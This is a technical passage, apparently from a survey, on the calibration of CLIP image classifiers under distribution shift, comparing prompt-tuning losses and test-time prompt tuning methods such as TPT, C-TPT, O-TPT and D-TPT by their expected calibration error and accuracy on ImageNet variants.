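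Underconfidence could explain the pattern. Both losses hold the logits near their zero-shot range, which tends to keep confidence near its zero-shot level, but MaPLe is far more accurate than zero-shot CLIP in these tests, especially on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The next table shows what would happen if ZS-Norm kept average confidence exactly at the zero-shot level, assuming that zero-shot CLIP is overconfident on the first three sets and underconfident on ImageNet-R.

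| Test set | Zero-shot confidence | Accuracy with ZS-Norm | Predicted underconfidence | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.3% | 66.2% | 2.9 | 3.41 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 51.0% | 53.2% | 2.3 | 4.12 |
| ImageNet-A | 56.2% | 68.4% | 12.3 | 6.98 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.0% | 85.2% | 12.2 | 7.13 |

The prediction correctly separates the two sets with large errors from the two with small ones. It is too high for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, so MaPLe's confidence on those sets must have risen above zero-shot CLIP's. This would happen if MaPLe were given a shorter class list than zero-shot CLIP.

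The same reasoning can explain why these results differ from those of Murugesan and colleagues. MaPLe was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the shifted sets by about 3 points in their tests and by 11 points in those of Sharifdeen and colleagues. Holding confidence near the zero-shot level does little harm when accuracy is also near that level. It also helps a model such as CoOp, whose logit range was too wide.

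Results on new classes are broadly consistent with this. Sharifdeen and colleagues report the following averages over 11 datasets:

| ECE on new classes | CoOp | MaPLe | KgCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration loss | 12.45 | 5.76 | 3.71 |
| ZS-Norm | 7.14 | 6.93 | 4.16 |
| Penalty | 5.20 | 5.95 | 4.75 |
| TCPT | 4.79 | 4.23 | 3.33 |

ZS-Norm and Penalty lower ECE substantially for CoOp, the most overconfident method, but not for the other two. MaPLe's average ECE rises under ZS-Norm only because of Caltech101, where ECE jumps from 1.62 to 23.02. Without that dataset, ZS-Norm would lower MaPLe's average from 6.18 to 5.32.

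Poorly chosen settings may also have contributed to the weak results. With Penalty, MaPLe's accuracy on the trained classes of EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, fell from 91.13% to 36.77%, well below zero-shot CLIP's 57%. A penalty that strong prevents the prompt from learning the task. But Penalty left accuracy on ImageNet almost unchanged, so such a failure can't explain its high error on the shifted sets.

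TCPT lowers MaPLe's average ECE by 0.37 points, from 3.19 to 2.82. About three quarters of that drop comes from ImageNet-R, while ECE on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch changes by 0.05 or less. Differences of this size can arise by chance. For another prompt method, MMRL, Ahamed and colleagues found that ECE varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on trained classes, averaged over ten datasets. The same trained prompt is tested on all four shifted sets, so a lucky run could lower ECE on several of them at once.

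M-PFT reduces calibration error more than TCPT does. Ahamed and colleagues report an average ECE, including ImageNet, of 2.03 for M-PFT, 2.73 for TCPT and 3.00 for plain MaPLe. M-PFT's lead over TCPT comes from ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, and it is slightly worse on the other two sets.

The two improvements have different causes. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy fell by 0.75 points and ECE fell by 1.62. If MaPLe was overconfident there, M-PFT lowered its average confidence by about 2.4 points, as a calibration loss should. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy rose by 5.4 points and ECE fell by 1.9. If MaPLe was overconfident there too, average confidence rose by 3.5 points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose more. It isn't clear why accuracy on sketches rose so much, since neither of M-PFT's loss terms uses sketches and accuracy on ImageNet barely changed.

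### New classes compared with new images

M-PFT improves calibration most for CoOp on new classes, where average ECE over ten datasets drops from 12.63 to 4.75. A large part of this drop comes from aircraft photographs, where ECE falls from 30.44 to 12.56, and textures, where it falls from 20.82 to 5.07. Accuracy also rises by 3.4 points, which by itself reduces overconfidence.

CoOp has no M-PFT results on shifted images, so only MaPLe allows a direct comparison between the two tests:

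| Change in MaPLe's ECE | New classes, all datasets | New classes, ImageNet only | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZS-Norm | 5.76 → 6.93 | 1.93 → 3.67 | 3.19 → 5.41 |
| Penalty | 5.76 → 5.95 | 1.93 → 1.49 | 3.19 → 5.76 |
| TCPT | 5.76 → 4.23 | 1.93 → 1.74 | 3.19 → 2.82 |
| M-PFT | 6.18 → 4.08 | 1.93 → 1.60 | 3.19 → 2.03 |

TCPT lowers ECE by 1.53 points on new classes and 0.37 points on shifted images. M-PFT lowers it by 2.10 and 1.16 points respectively, which is a relative reduction of about a third in both cases. But most of the datasets in the new-class averages are small and specialised. On ImageNet's own new classes, both methods lower ECE by less than they do on the shifted sets. Penalty lowers ECE on these classes but raises it on the shifted sets.

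CoOp's ECE on new classes improved so much partly because training the prompt had raised it about 8 points above zero-shot CLIP's 4.65 on the same ten datasets. M-PFT brought it back to 4.75, almost exactly the zero-shot level. In the ViT-B/16 tests by Murugesan and colleagues, training raised CoOp's ECE on the shifted sets by less than 2 points, so a loss that removed that whole increase would lower ECE far less than on new classes.

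With SigLIP, the improvement also depends on the starting point. CoOp's ECE on new classes is 6.94, and M-PFT lowers it to 4.87, a reduction of about 2 points instead of 8.

### Why training can't measure the shift

These losses are computed from ImageNet photographs, their labels and the text features of class names or other words, never from shifted images. A model's confidence and accuracy can both change on sketches, but the training loss doesn't measure either change.

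Suppose a learned prompt is tested on two collections of drawings. Its average confidence is 55% on both, but its accuracy is 55% on the first and 45% on the second. Training uses neither collection, so it produces the same prompt whichever one is tested. That prompt can't be calibrated on both, whatever terms its loss contains.

A loss on the text features can still limit how far the prompt moves predictions on unfamiliar images from zero-shot CLIP's, as the bound on M-PFT's anchor shows. But zero-shot CLIP itself has an ECE of more than 8 on ImageNet-A. If the anchor held perfectly, the learned prompt would match zero-shot CLIP's confidence on every image and repeat its errors. The guarantee is weaker for MaPLe because its trainable vectors also change the image features, which neither moment matching nor M-PFT's two terms constrain directly.

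Tuning the weight λ doesn't supply the missing information either. Sharifdeen and colleagues chose the weight of moment matching using one dataset each of everyday objects, food and textures. The average ECE over trained and new classes was 4.01 at a weight of 1, 2.51 at the chosen value of 5, and 4.12 at 8. These differences are several times larger than TCPT's gain on the shifted sets, and the best weight for food and textures may not be the best for sketches. Unlabelled sketches would show how confident the model is on them, but checking whether that confidence is justified requires labels.

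## Why tuning the prompt on each test image makes CLIP overconfident

TPT, the method of Shu and colleagues, tunes the prompt on the shifted test image itself, which no training loss can do. Because the image has no label, TPT can only make the prediction more certain and cannot check whether it is correct.

### The procedure for one image

TPT starts from the prompt "a photo of a" and treats its four word vectors as trainable, which gives 2,048 numbers to adjust. The steps for each test image are:

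1. Make 63 randomly cropped and resized copies of the image. With the original, this gives 64 views.
2. Classify every view with the starting prompt and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, about six, and discard the rest.
4. Average the class probabilities over the remaining views.
5. Change the prompt by one gradient step that lowers the entropy of this average.
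6. Classify the original image with the new prompt, and report that prediction and its confidence.
7. Restore the starting prompt before the next image.

With *n* remaining views and *p<sub>v</sub>* for the prediction on view *v*, steps 4 and 5 use

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n} p_v, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} = H(\bar{p})$$

Step 3 removes crops that leave out the object. With ResNet-50, this filtering raised TPT's average accuracy on the shifted sets from 42.3% to 43.9%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A by 3 points. But a crop that shows only a misleading background can also produce a confident prediction, and a filter based on entropy will keep that crop.

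The reset in step 7 is essential. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested tuning without it, so changes to the prompt accumulated from image to image. Accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%, because errors in early updates distorted later ones.

In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that TPT took 442 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 71 for zero-shot CLIP, and used ten times as much memory.

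### Why lower entropy means higher confidence

For a single prediction, the effect of each logit on the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\,(\ln p_i + H)$$

A step that lowers entropy therefore raises the logit of any class whose probability is above e<sup>−*H*</sup> and lowers the others. The leading class is above this threshold unless all classes are tied. Unlike the cross-entropy gradient, *p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*, the entropy gradient has no term like *y<sub>i</sub>* that marks the correct class, so the step is the same whether the leading class is right or wrong.

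Here is a made-up prediction over three classes, with an entropy of 0.90 and a threshold of 41%. The step subtracts each gradient from its logit:

| Class | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | 60% | −0.23 | 68% |
| Carp | 30% | +0.09 | 24% |
| Orange | 10% | +0.14 | 8% |

The entropy falls to 0.81. Suppose CLIP makes this prediction for ten images, six of which show a goldfish. Before the step, its confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is zero. Afterwards its confidence is 68%, but it is still right on six images, so its ECE is 8 points.

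TPT can change the logits only through the prompt, so it can't adjust them one by one, but its optimiser makes it even less sensitive to how confident a prediction already is. Shu and colleagues use AdamW with a learning rate of 0.005, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, that estimate comes from the gradient itself, so the division leaves little more than the gradient's sign. If the optimiser is reset for each image, nearly all of the prompt's 2,048 numbers move by about 0.005, whether the average prediction was 50% or 95% confident.

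Lowering entropy doesn't necessarily correct a wrong answer, even though low entropy usually accompanies correct answers. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy across batches of images. That correlation makes entropy useful for choosing views.

### How the other views change the answer

TPT can still improve accuracy, because the views share one set of text features. Suppose that CLIP gives the correct class 45% and another class 55% on the original image, but gives the correct class the higher probability on the selected crops. If the gradient step adds 0.5 to the correct class's logit lead on every view, its probability on the original rises to 57% and the prediction changes. If CLIP had already given that class 73% on the original, the same step would raise its confidence to 82% without changing the prediction.

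The entropy of the average has two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n} H(p_v) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(p_v \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual views. The second is how much the views disagree, measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. For two views that give a class 80% and 30%, the total of 0.69 is 0.56 from uncertainty plus 0.13 from disagreement. TPT can therefore lower its loss by making the views agree, by making each one more confident, or both.

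The accuracy gain does not seem to depend on the entropy step. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) cites the ZERO paper's result that the step does not change the top class of the averaged prediction. ZERO, a later method, omits the step and chooses a class by a vote among the selected views. In Huang and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/16, ZERO averaged 60.9% on the shifted sets, against 59.9% for TPT and 57.2% for zero-shot CLIP. ZERO has no ECE because its vote gives a class but no confidence.

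Other experiments by Huang and colleagues also suggest that the gain comes mainly from the views. Using more views added 3.8 points to TPT's accuracy with a single gradient step, and filtering them added about 3. Increasing the steps from one to 20 raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, but took 15 times as long. These figures appear to be for ImageNet-A, where ZERO reaches 56.1% without gradient steps. The extra steps may only move the original image's prediction towards the answer already predicted from the crops.

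In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) identify a second problem besides the entropy loss. TPT lowers entropy on the selected views but reports the confidence of its prediction for the original image, which the loss doesn't directly control. They replace the loss with the KL divergence from the views' average prediction to the prediction for the original image. If a class's average probability is 55% across the views but 73% for the original image, the 73% is too confident by comparison, and the new loss tends to lower it.

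Before averaging, they also divide each view's logits by a temperature that depends on its confidence, from 10 for the least confident views to 0.1 for the most confident. This sharpens the predictions for views with a confidence above 91% and softens the rest.

The new method was tested on ten specialised datasets, which include flowers, textures and satellite images but no shifted sets. Average ECE was 11.67 with TPT and 3.65 with the new method, while accuracy rose from 64.6% to 65.7%. This supports the idea that the entropy loss causes much of the calibration error, although the softer targets may account for part of the improvement.

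### The cost on the shifted sets

Yoon and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE before and after TPT. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A after tuning is calculated here from the published average.

| Test set | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 ECE | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.8 → 63.0 | 3.01 → 11.1 | 51.4 → 54.6 | 3.33 → 13.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1 → 47.5 | 4.95 → 16.1 | 33.3 → 35.1 | 3.15 → 13.7 |
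| ImageNet-A | 47.8 → 52.6 | 8.61 → 16.4 | 21.7 → about 25 | 21.3 → 31.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 → 76.7 | 3.58 → 4.36 | 56.0 → 58.9 | 2.07 → 9.18 |
| Average | 57.2 → 59.9 | 5.04 → 12.0 | 40.6 → 43.5 | 7.46 → 16.7 |

Both models gain nearly 3 points of accuracy, but their average ECE more than doubles. The tradeoff is worst on sketches, where ViT-B/16's accuracy rises by 1.4 points and its calibration error rises by 11.

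The shift causes little of the increase in calibration error under TPT. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, TPT raises ViT-B/16's ECE from 2.12 to 10.6, about as much as on ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-A. The shift mainly affects the ECE before tuning. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 21.3 before tuning, and TPT added 10 points.

ViT-B/16's ECE on ImageNet-R rises by less than a point, probably because the model is slightly underconfident on these images before tuning. The renditions don't by themselves keep the increase small, since ResNet-50's ECE rises by 7 points on the same images.

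Tuning still worsens calibration when it starts from four hand-written templates and the tuned logits are averaged. ViT-B/16's average ECE rises from 6.10 to 10.9, and ResNet-50's from 9.06 to 15.8.

### Confidence without a new prediction

Higher average confidence could be justified if the model had also switched to better answers. To separate the two effects, Jiang and colleagues looked only at ImageNet-A images where the adapted and zero-shot predictions were the same class. Accuracy on these images can't change, so any change in ECE must come from confidence.

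For TPT with ViT-B/16, this group contains 82.85% of the images. The 12.9-point rise in their average confidence raised ECE by 10.5 points. Jiang and colleagues call this "prediction-preserving sharpening".

If every bin had been overconfident from the start, ECE would have risen by the full 12.9 points instead of 10.5. Some bins must therefore have been underconfident before tuning, and TPT raised their confidence closer to their accuracy. This is plausible because images with a stable prediction are probably easier than the rest.

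TPT's whole accuracy gain on ImageNet-A comes from the other 17% of images, about 1,290 out of 7,500, where it changed the prediction. Accuracy over the full set rose from 47.8% to 52.0%, or about 310 more correct predictions. TPT therefore made a net gain of about 24 correct predictions for every 100 it changed. The last column of the next table gives this figure for three other methods, described below.

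| Method | Images with the same prediction | Rise in confidence on them (points) | Rise in ECE on them (points) | Net correct answers gained per 100 changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.85% | 12.90 | 10.50 | 24 |
| TPS | 65.89% | 29.74 | 20.34 | 31 |
| TDA | 89.93% | 8.78 | 8.59 | 12 |
| DPE | 61.21% | 29.48 | 19.18 | 26 |

Jiang and colleagues also found that ECE rose most for the combinations of method and dataset where entropy fell furthest below its zero-shot level. Within ImageNet-A, larger falls in an image's entropy came with larger increases in confidence relative to accuracy. They found no consistent pattern among images whose entropy did not fall. Their correction therefore restores an image's zero-shot entropy only if adaptation has lowered it.

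Sharpening can also improve calibration. On Caltech101, an easy dataset where zero-shot ViT-B/16 is underconfident, TPT lowered ECE from 5.07 to 3.56, and DPE lowered it to 1.69. Yoon and colleagues also found that TPT lowered ECE there, from 5.50 to 4.51. Sharpening harms calibration on ImageNet-A, however, and without labels TPT has no way to distinguish the two cases.

### Test-time methods that do not tune a prompt

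Jiang and colleagues measured four alternatives to TPT on the shifted sets. TPS (test-time prototype shifting) uses TPT's entropy loss but moves the text features directly. TDA adjusts predictions with stored features from earlier test images. DPE (dual prototype evolving) updates text and image representations of each class as it processes more images. DLAE (dynamic logits adjustment and exploration) adjusts the logits. All figures are for ViT-B/16, before any confidence correction.

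| Method | Average accuracy | ECE, ImageNet-V2 | ECE, ImageNet-Sketch | ECE, ImageNet-A | ECE, ImageNet-R | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.19% | 3.14 | 4.87 | 8.33 | 3.54 | 4.97 |
| TPT | 59.80% | 11.58 | 15.60 | 16.74 | 4.43 | 12.09 |
| TPS | 63.23% | 28.50 | 34.80 | 34.29 | 16.28 | 28.47 |
| TDA | 58.51% | 15.09 | 11.92 | 15.21 | 1.50 | 10.93 |
| DPE | 63.87% | 22.43 | 23.64 | 35.26 | 8.15 | 22.37 |
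| DLAE | 64.09% | 21.70 | 22.56 | 34.13 | 7.47 | 21.47 |

The TPT results closely match those of Yoon and colleagues. TPS has more than twice TPT's average ECE, although both methods use the same loss. One plausible reason is that TPS can move each class separately, using 512 numbers per class, whereas TPT moves all classes through the same four vectors. This extra freedom means a step can lower entropy further.

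TDA uses no entropy loss or gradient steps, yet its average ECE is also more than twice that of zero-shot CLIP. It adds to the logits of classes whose stored examples resemble the image, which can widen the leading class's margin. Minimising entropy is therefore one of several causes of overconfidence.

Many papers had copied their baseline figures from earlier work that used other prompts or model versions, so Sheng and colleagues tested a wider selection of 15 methods on 15 datasets under common conditions, including the same prompt. For the methods that use many views of an image, they combined one lightly altered view with 63 from AugMix, which alters images more strongly. They measured ECE with ResNet-50 and 20 bins.

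The results include MTA, which combines the image features of the views without training, and RLCF, which uses a CLIP model to score candidate answers and adapts towards higher scores. BoostAdapter combines stored examples with selected views of the current image, and ECALP spreads class labels over a graph that links test images and prompts. The averages below are calculated from the results for each set and cover only the shifted sets, while the published ECE averages also include ImageNet.

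| Method | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 40.7% | 7.1 |
| TPT | 43.8% | 17.7 |
| MTA | 43.9% | 22.6 |
| RLCF | 44.2% | 30.7 |
| TPS | 43.8% | 38.5 |
| TDA | 42.2% | 12.8 |
| BoostAdapter | 44.9% | 26.8 |
| ECALP | 42.5% | 56.4 |

The most accurate method beats TPT by only about one point, which is why Sheng and colleagues question how much progress the field has made since 2022. The methods differ far more in calibration. TPS has the same accuracy as TPT, but its ECE is more than twice as high. On ImageNet-A, ECALP has an accuracy of 22.3% and an ECE of 75.8, so its average confidence is 98% if all of its calibration error is overconfidence.

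In Sheng and colleagues' results on ImageNet and the shifted sets, adaptation raised ECE in 59 of the 60 combinations of method and test set. The exception was TDA on ImageNet-R, where ECE fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

R-TPT, one of the other methods, lowers the entropy of each selected view separately, which removes the disagreement term from TPT's loss. Its average ECE on the shifted sets is 16.6, about a point below TPT's, so making individual views more confident is evidently enough to cause most of the error. The comparison isn't exact, because R-TPT also combines several views for its final answer.

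TPT raised SigLIP's average accuracy on the shifted sets by 0.9 points, from 67.3% to 68.2%, compared with 3.6 points for CLIP with an image encoder of the same size.

Sheng and colleagues also tested whether confidence could be used to identify images that belong to none of the available classes. They removed half the classes from each of ten specialised datasets, then compared confidence on images from the remaining and removed classes. With zero-shot ResNet-50, a random image from a remaining class had higher confidence than one from a removed class 66.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This fell to 64.6% with TPT and 62.1% with RLCF.

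## Spreading class text features apart during test-time tuning

TPT makes CLIP overconfident because its loss rewards certainty whether or not the answer is right. Several later methods add a second term to that loss to control how the text features of the classes are arranged. The term needs only the class names, so these methods still work on unlabelled images. Most of them build on C-TPT (calibrated test-time prompt tuning) by Yoon and colleagues.

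### Eighty templates with different calibration

C-TPT grew out of an experiment with hand-written prompts. Yoon and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy and ECE with each of 80 templates from Radford and colleagues, such as "a photo of a" and "a tattoo of the". Templates with nearly the same accuracy often had clearly different ECE, and a larger set of 320 templates showed the same pattern on 11 datasets. CLIP's image features don't depend on the template, so the differences in ECE had to come from the text features.

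Yoon and colleagues then plotted the text features of five templates for the Caltech101 classes, using ResNet-50. The features of all classes lay close together with poorly calibrated templates, such as "the nearest shape in this image is", but spread out and grouped by class with well-calibrated ones, such as "a" or "a toy". They suggest that a descriptive template can keep the text features from settling near their own class.

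*A-TPT* (Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the same five templates. Its angular distance measures how far apart the class features point. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows what CLIP's average confidence would be if all of its calibration error were underconfidence.

| Template | Angular distance | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence if underconfident |
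|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.643 | 83.2% | 5.66 | 77.5% |
| "this is a photo of" | 0.622 | 82.4% | 6.15 | 76.3% |
| "a toy" | 0.600 | 82.8% | 6.65 | 76.2% |
| "there are … objects" | 0.543 | 81.1% | 9.25 | 71.9% |
| "the nearest shape in this image is" | 0.461 | 80.1% | 10.84 | 69.3% |

ECE nearly doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, while accuracy falls by about 3 points.

### The dispersion measure and the loss

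To put a number on this spread, Yoon and colleagues defined the average text feature dispersion (ATFD), the mean distance of the class features from their centre:

$$\text{ATFD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert w_i - \bar{w} \rVert, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

Here *N* is the number of classes and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the text feature of class *i*. If the features have length 1, the dispersion can't exceed 1. For two classes, it is 0.5 when their features are 60° apart and 0.71 when they are 90° apart.

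For each dataset, they kept only the templates within 3 points of the best accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not drive the result. Among these templates, those with higher dispersion tended to have lower ECE, with an average correlation of −0.70 for ResNet-50 and −0.76 for ViT-B/16.

C-TPT rewards dispersion while TPT tunes the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} - \lambda \cdot \text{ATFD}$$

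C-TPT otherwise follows TPT, taking one gradient step per image and then resetting the prompt. It needs no label for the image it classifies, but Yoon and colleagues used labelled validation images from several datasets, with ResNet-50, to choose the weight λ. As λ rose, dispersion rose and ECE fell, and both levelled off when λ reached about 50. Accuracy sometimes dropped by about a point.

On 11 ordinary benchmarks (ImageNet and ten other datasets, most of them specialised), C-TPT with λ = 50 lowered TPT's average ECE from 11.7 to 6.20 for ResNet-50 and from 11.6 to 5.13 for ViT-B/16. Average accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points.

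### What the later methods change

A large average distance from the centre can hide two classes that almost coincide. O-TPT (orthogonal test-time prompt tuning), which Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues published in 2025, therefore acts on every pair of classes. Fillioux, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *SoC*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(w_i, w_j)^2$$

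The sum is zero when all text features are at right angles to each other. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, while a pair with a cosine of 0.3 adds only 0.09, so O-TPT pushes hardest on the most similar classes.

Ahamed and colleagues object that this target cannot be reached on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 text features have 512 dimensions, so at most 512 of them can be mutually orthogonal, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In two dimensions, for example, four class features at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° incur the same O-TPT penalty as two features at 0° and two at 90°, even though CLIP cannot tell apart the classes in each pair under the second arrangement.

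Their own method, A-TPT, maximises the smallest angle between any two text features, which rules out such pairs. The idea comes from the Tammes problem of placing points on a sphere as far from their nearest neighbours as possible. Ahamed and colleagues also argue that O-TPT leaves space unused when there are few classes. The difference is small in principle, since the smallest angle between ten classes can be at most 96.4°, compared with the 90° that O-TPT aims for.

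Fillioux and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that O-TPT separates similar classes too much. Their example is from EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset whose ten classes include annual and permanent crop land. Zero-shot CLIP mislabels one image of annual crop land but splits the probability between these two classes, which fairly reflects the uncertainty. O-TPT pushes their text features apart, and the wrong class then gets high confidence.

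Their method, SoC (semantic orthogonal calibration), limits the push. For a pair of classes with similarity *s*, the penalty is

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} s^2/2 & \text{if } s \le \delta \\ \delta\,(s - \delta/2) & \text{if } s > \delta \end{cases}$$

Below the threshold δ, the push between two class text features grows with their similarity, as in O-TPT, but above δ it is the same for every pair. Fillioux and colleagues first rescale the similarities to run from 0 to 1, then set δ at their 20th percentile, so about four in five pairs lie above it.

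That choice brings SoC close to C-TPT. If the penalty pushes most pairs apart equally, it mainly lowers their average similarity. For features of length 1, the average squared distance from the centre is 1 minus the average similarity, counting each class's similarity to itself. Lowering average similarity is therefore nearly the same as raising dispersion. The two methods differ more in how strongly they apply the term.

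TCA (test-time calibration via attribute alignment) changes the words of the prompt as well as the loss. Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting without Panic*, ask a large language model for visual attributes of each class and rank them by their similarity to the class name. They place each of the top two between "a photo of a" and the class name, which gives two text features per class. The loss is

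$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} - \alpha \cdot \text{ATFD} + \beta \cdot \text{spread within classes}$$

Here ATFD uses the average feature of each class, and the last term is the distance of a class's two features from that average. The step changes only the vectors for "a photo of a", not the attributes, to keep the prompt from overfitting to a single image.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report an average ECE of 4.11 for TCA, 6.12 for C-TPT and 11.7 for TPT on 11 benchmark datasets. The comparison with C-TPT doesn't separate the effect of the new loss from that of the new template, which can change ECE on its own.

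*D-TPT* (Han and Hwang, 2025) works within each text feature rather than on the relations between classes. Han and Hwang found that one value in each of CLIP's text features is far larger than the rest, and that it occurs at the same position for every class. Image features also have a dominant position, but a different one. When they masked each position in turn and measured the change in the predicted probabilities, the dominant positions had by far the largest effect. Replacing the dominant text value with its average over the classes lowered average ECE, both for zero-shot CLIP and after TPT.

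D-TPT therefore adds a penalty for uneven text features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{softmax}(w_i) \,\|\, U\bigr)$$

The softmax turns the numbers of one text feature into a distribution, and *U* is the uniform distribution over the same positions. Minimising the divergence maximises the entropy of the softmax distribution. This entropy differs from TPT's, which is computed over the class probabilities. The penalty is tiny, which explains why Han and Hwang set λ to 100,000. For a feature of length 1 with its whole length in one of 512 positions, the divergence would be only 0.0019.

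Choi and colleagues do not need a term on the text features because their revised objective replaces the entropy loss, removing the reward for certainty that the other methods have to counteract.

### Results on the shifted sets

The table gives average ECE over the four shifted sets. Each row comes from one paper, which ran all the methods in that row.

| Comparison run by | Image encoder | Zero-shot CLIP | TPT | C-TPT | O-TPT | D-TPT | SoC |
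|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 7.46 | 16.7 | 12.1 | – | – | – |
| Han and Hwang | ResNet-50 | 7.19 | 17.06 | 8.99 | 8.97 | 8.05 | – |
| Yoon and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 5.04 | 12.0 | 5.82 | – | – | – |
| Han and Hwang | ViT-B/16 | 4.93 | 11.77 | 5.42 | 5.14 | 3.83 | – |
| Fillioux and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 4.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 9.9 | – | 8.4 |

All three calibration methods improve on TPT, but only D-TPT has a lower average ECE than zero-shot CLIP, and only with ViT-B/16. With ResNet-50, all three have a higher average ECE than zero-shot CLIP. With the larger ViT-L/14, the lowest average ECE is still nearly twice that of zero-shot CLIP.

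Some methods beat zero-shot CLIP on single datasets, which the averages don't show. In tests by Yoon and colleagues with ViT-B/16, C-TPT had an ECE of 1.54 on ImageNet-R, against 3.58 for zero-shot CLIP, and 8.16 on ImageNet-A, against 8.61. Its error was about twice the zero-shot level on ImageNet-V2, and 7.35 against 4.95 on ImageNet-Sketch. SoC with ViT-L/14 also beat zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R, with 1.4 against 2.5, but on none of the other three datasets. Zero-shot ViT-B/16 is probably underconfident on ImageNet-R, so a method that adds a little confidence can improve calibration there.

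D-TPT's better calibration came with lower accuracy than TPT's. With ViT-B/16, TPT raised average accuracy on the shifted sets from 57.2% to 60.2%, but D-TPT reached only 57.9%, slightly below C-TPT (58.3%) and O-TPT (58.5%). The trade-off was smaller with ResNet-50, where D-TPT had lower ECE and higher accuracy than both C-TPT and O-TPT, and its 42.9% accuracy was close to TPT's 43.4%.

Han and Hwang also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). AURC is computed by ranking the images by confidence and averaging the error rate over larger and larger shares of the ranking, so lower values are better. Multiplied by 1,000, it was 216 for zero-shot ViT-B/16, 211 for TPT, and between 210 and 211 for the three calibration methods. TPT therefore ranks its answers about as well as they do, although its ECE is more than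 twice as high. With ResNet-50, TPT's AURC of 383 was better than the 390 of both C-TPT and O-TPT. Higher accuracy also lowers AURC, which probably accounts for part of TPT's advantage with ResNet-50.

### How much of C-TPT's gain carries over

Yoon and colleagues tested C-TPT in four setups on the ordinary benchmarks and the shifted sets. The ensemble setups tune four templates separately and average their logits. The table shows how much C-TPT reduced TPT's ECE. The last two columns, calculated from the published averages, compare that reduction with the increase in ECE that TPT caused over zero-shot CLIP.

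| Setup | Cut in ECE, ordinary | Cut in ECE, shifted | Share of added error removed, ordinary | Share of added error removed, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one template | 47% | 28% | 90% | 50% |
| ViT-B/16, one template | 56% | 52% | 90% | 89% |
| ResNet-50, ensemble | 52% | 14% | 107% | 33% |
| ViT-B/16, ensemble | 53% | 24% | 129% | 54% |

With one template, ViT-B/16 keeps almost the whole gain, while ResNet-50 loses about two fifths of it. Either ensemble loses more than half. On the shifted sets, neither ensemble ended up better calibrated than before any tuning, but both did on the ordinary benchmarks, which is why their shares there exceed 100%.

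The shifted images may not account for all of this loss, because Yoon and colleagues also lowered λ from 50 to 20 for those datasets. A smaller λ gives the entropy loss more influence and should leave more overconfidence. Their results can't be used to separate the two effects, because the images and λ changed together.

Han and Hwang's rerun suggests that the weight matters. With ResNet-50, their C-TPT cut TPT's error by 45% on the ordinary benchmarks and 47% on the shifted sets. With ViT-B/16, the cuts were 56% and 54%. Their C-TPT also gained less accuracy on the shifted sets than Yoon and colleagues' version did. A larger weight would produce both differences, although other details of the two setups may have contributed.

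C-TPT's dispersion term also improves calibration in other test-time methods, though less than in TPT. PromptAlign tunes prompts in both encoders and matches the feature statistics of an image's altered views to those of training data. With ViT-B/16, its average ECE on the shifted sets was 12.1, about the same as TPT's. Adding the dispersion term with λ at 20 lowered this by 26%, to 9.00, with almost no loss of accuracy. With the same encoder and λ, the term lowered TPT's ECE by twice that percentage.

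### Starting from a trained prompt

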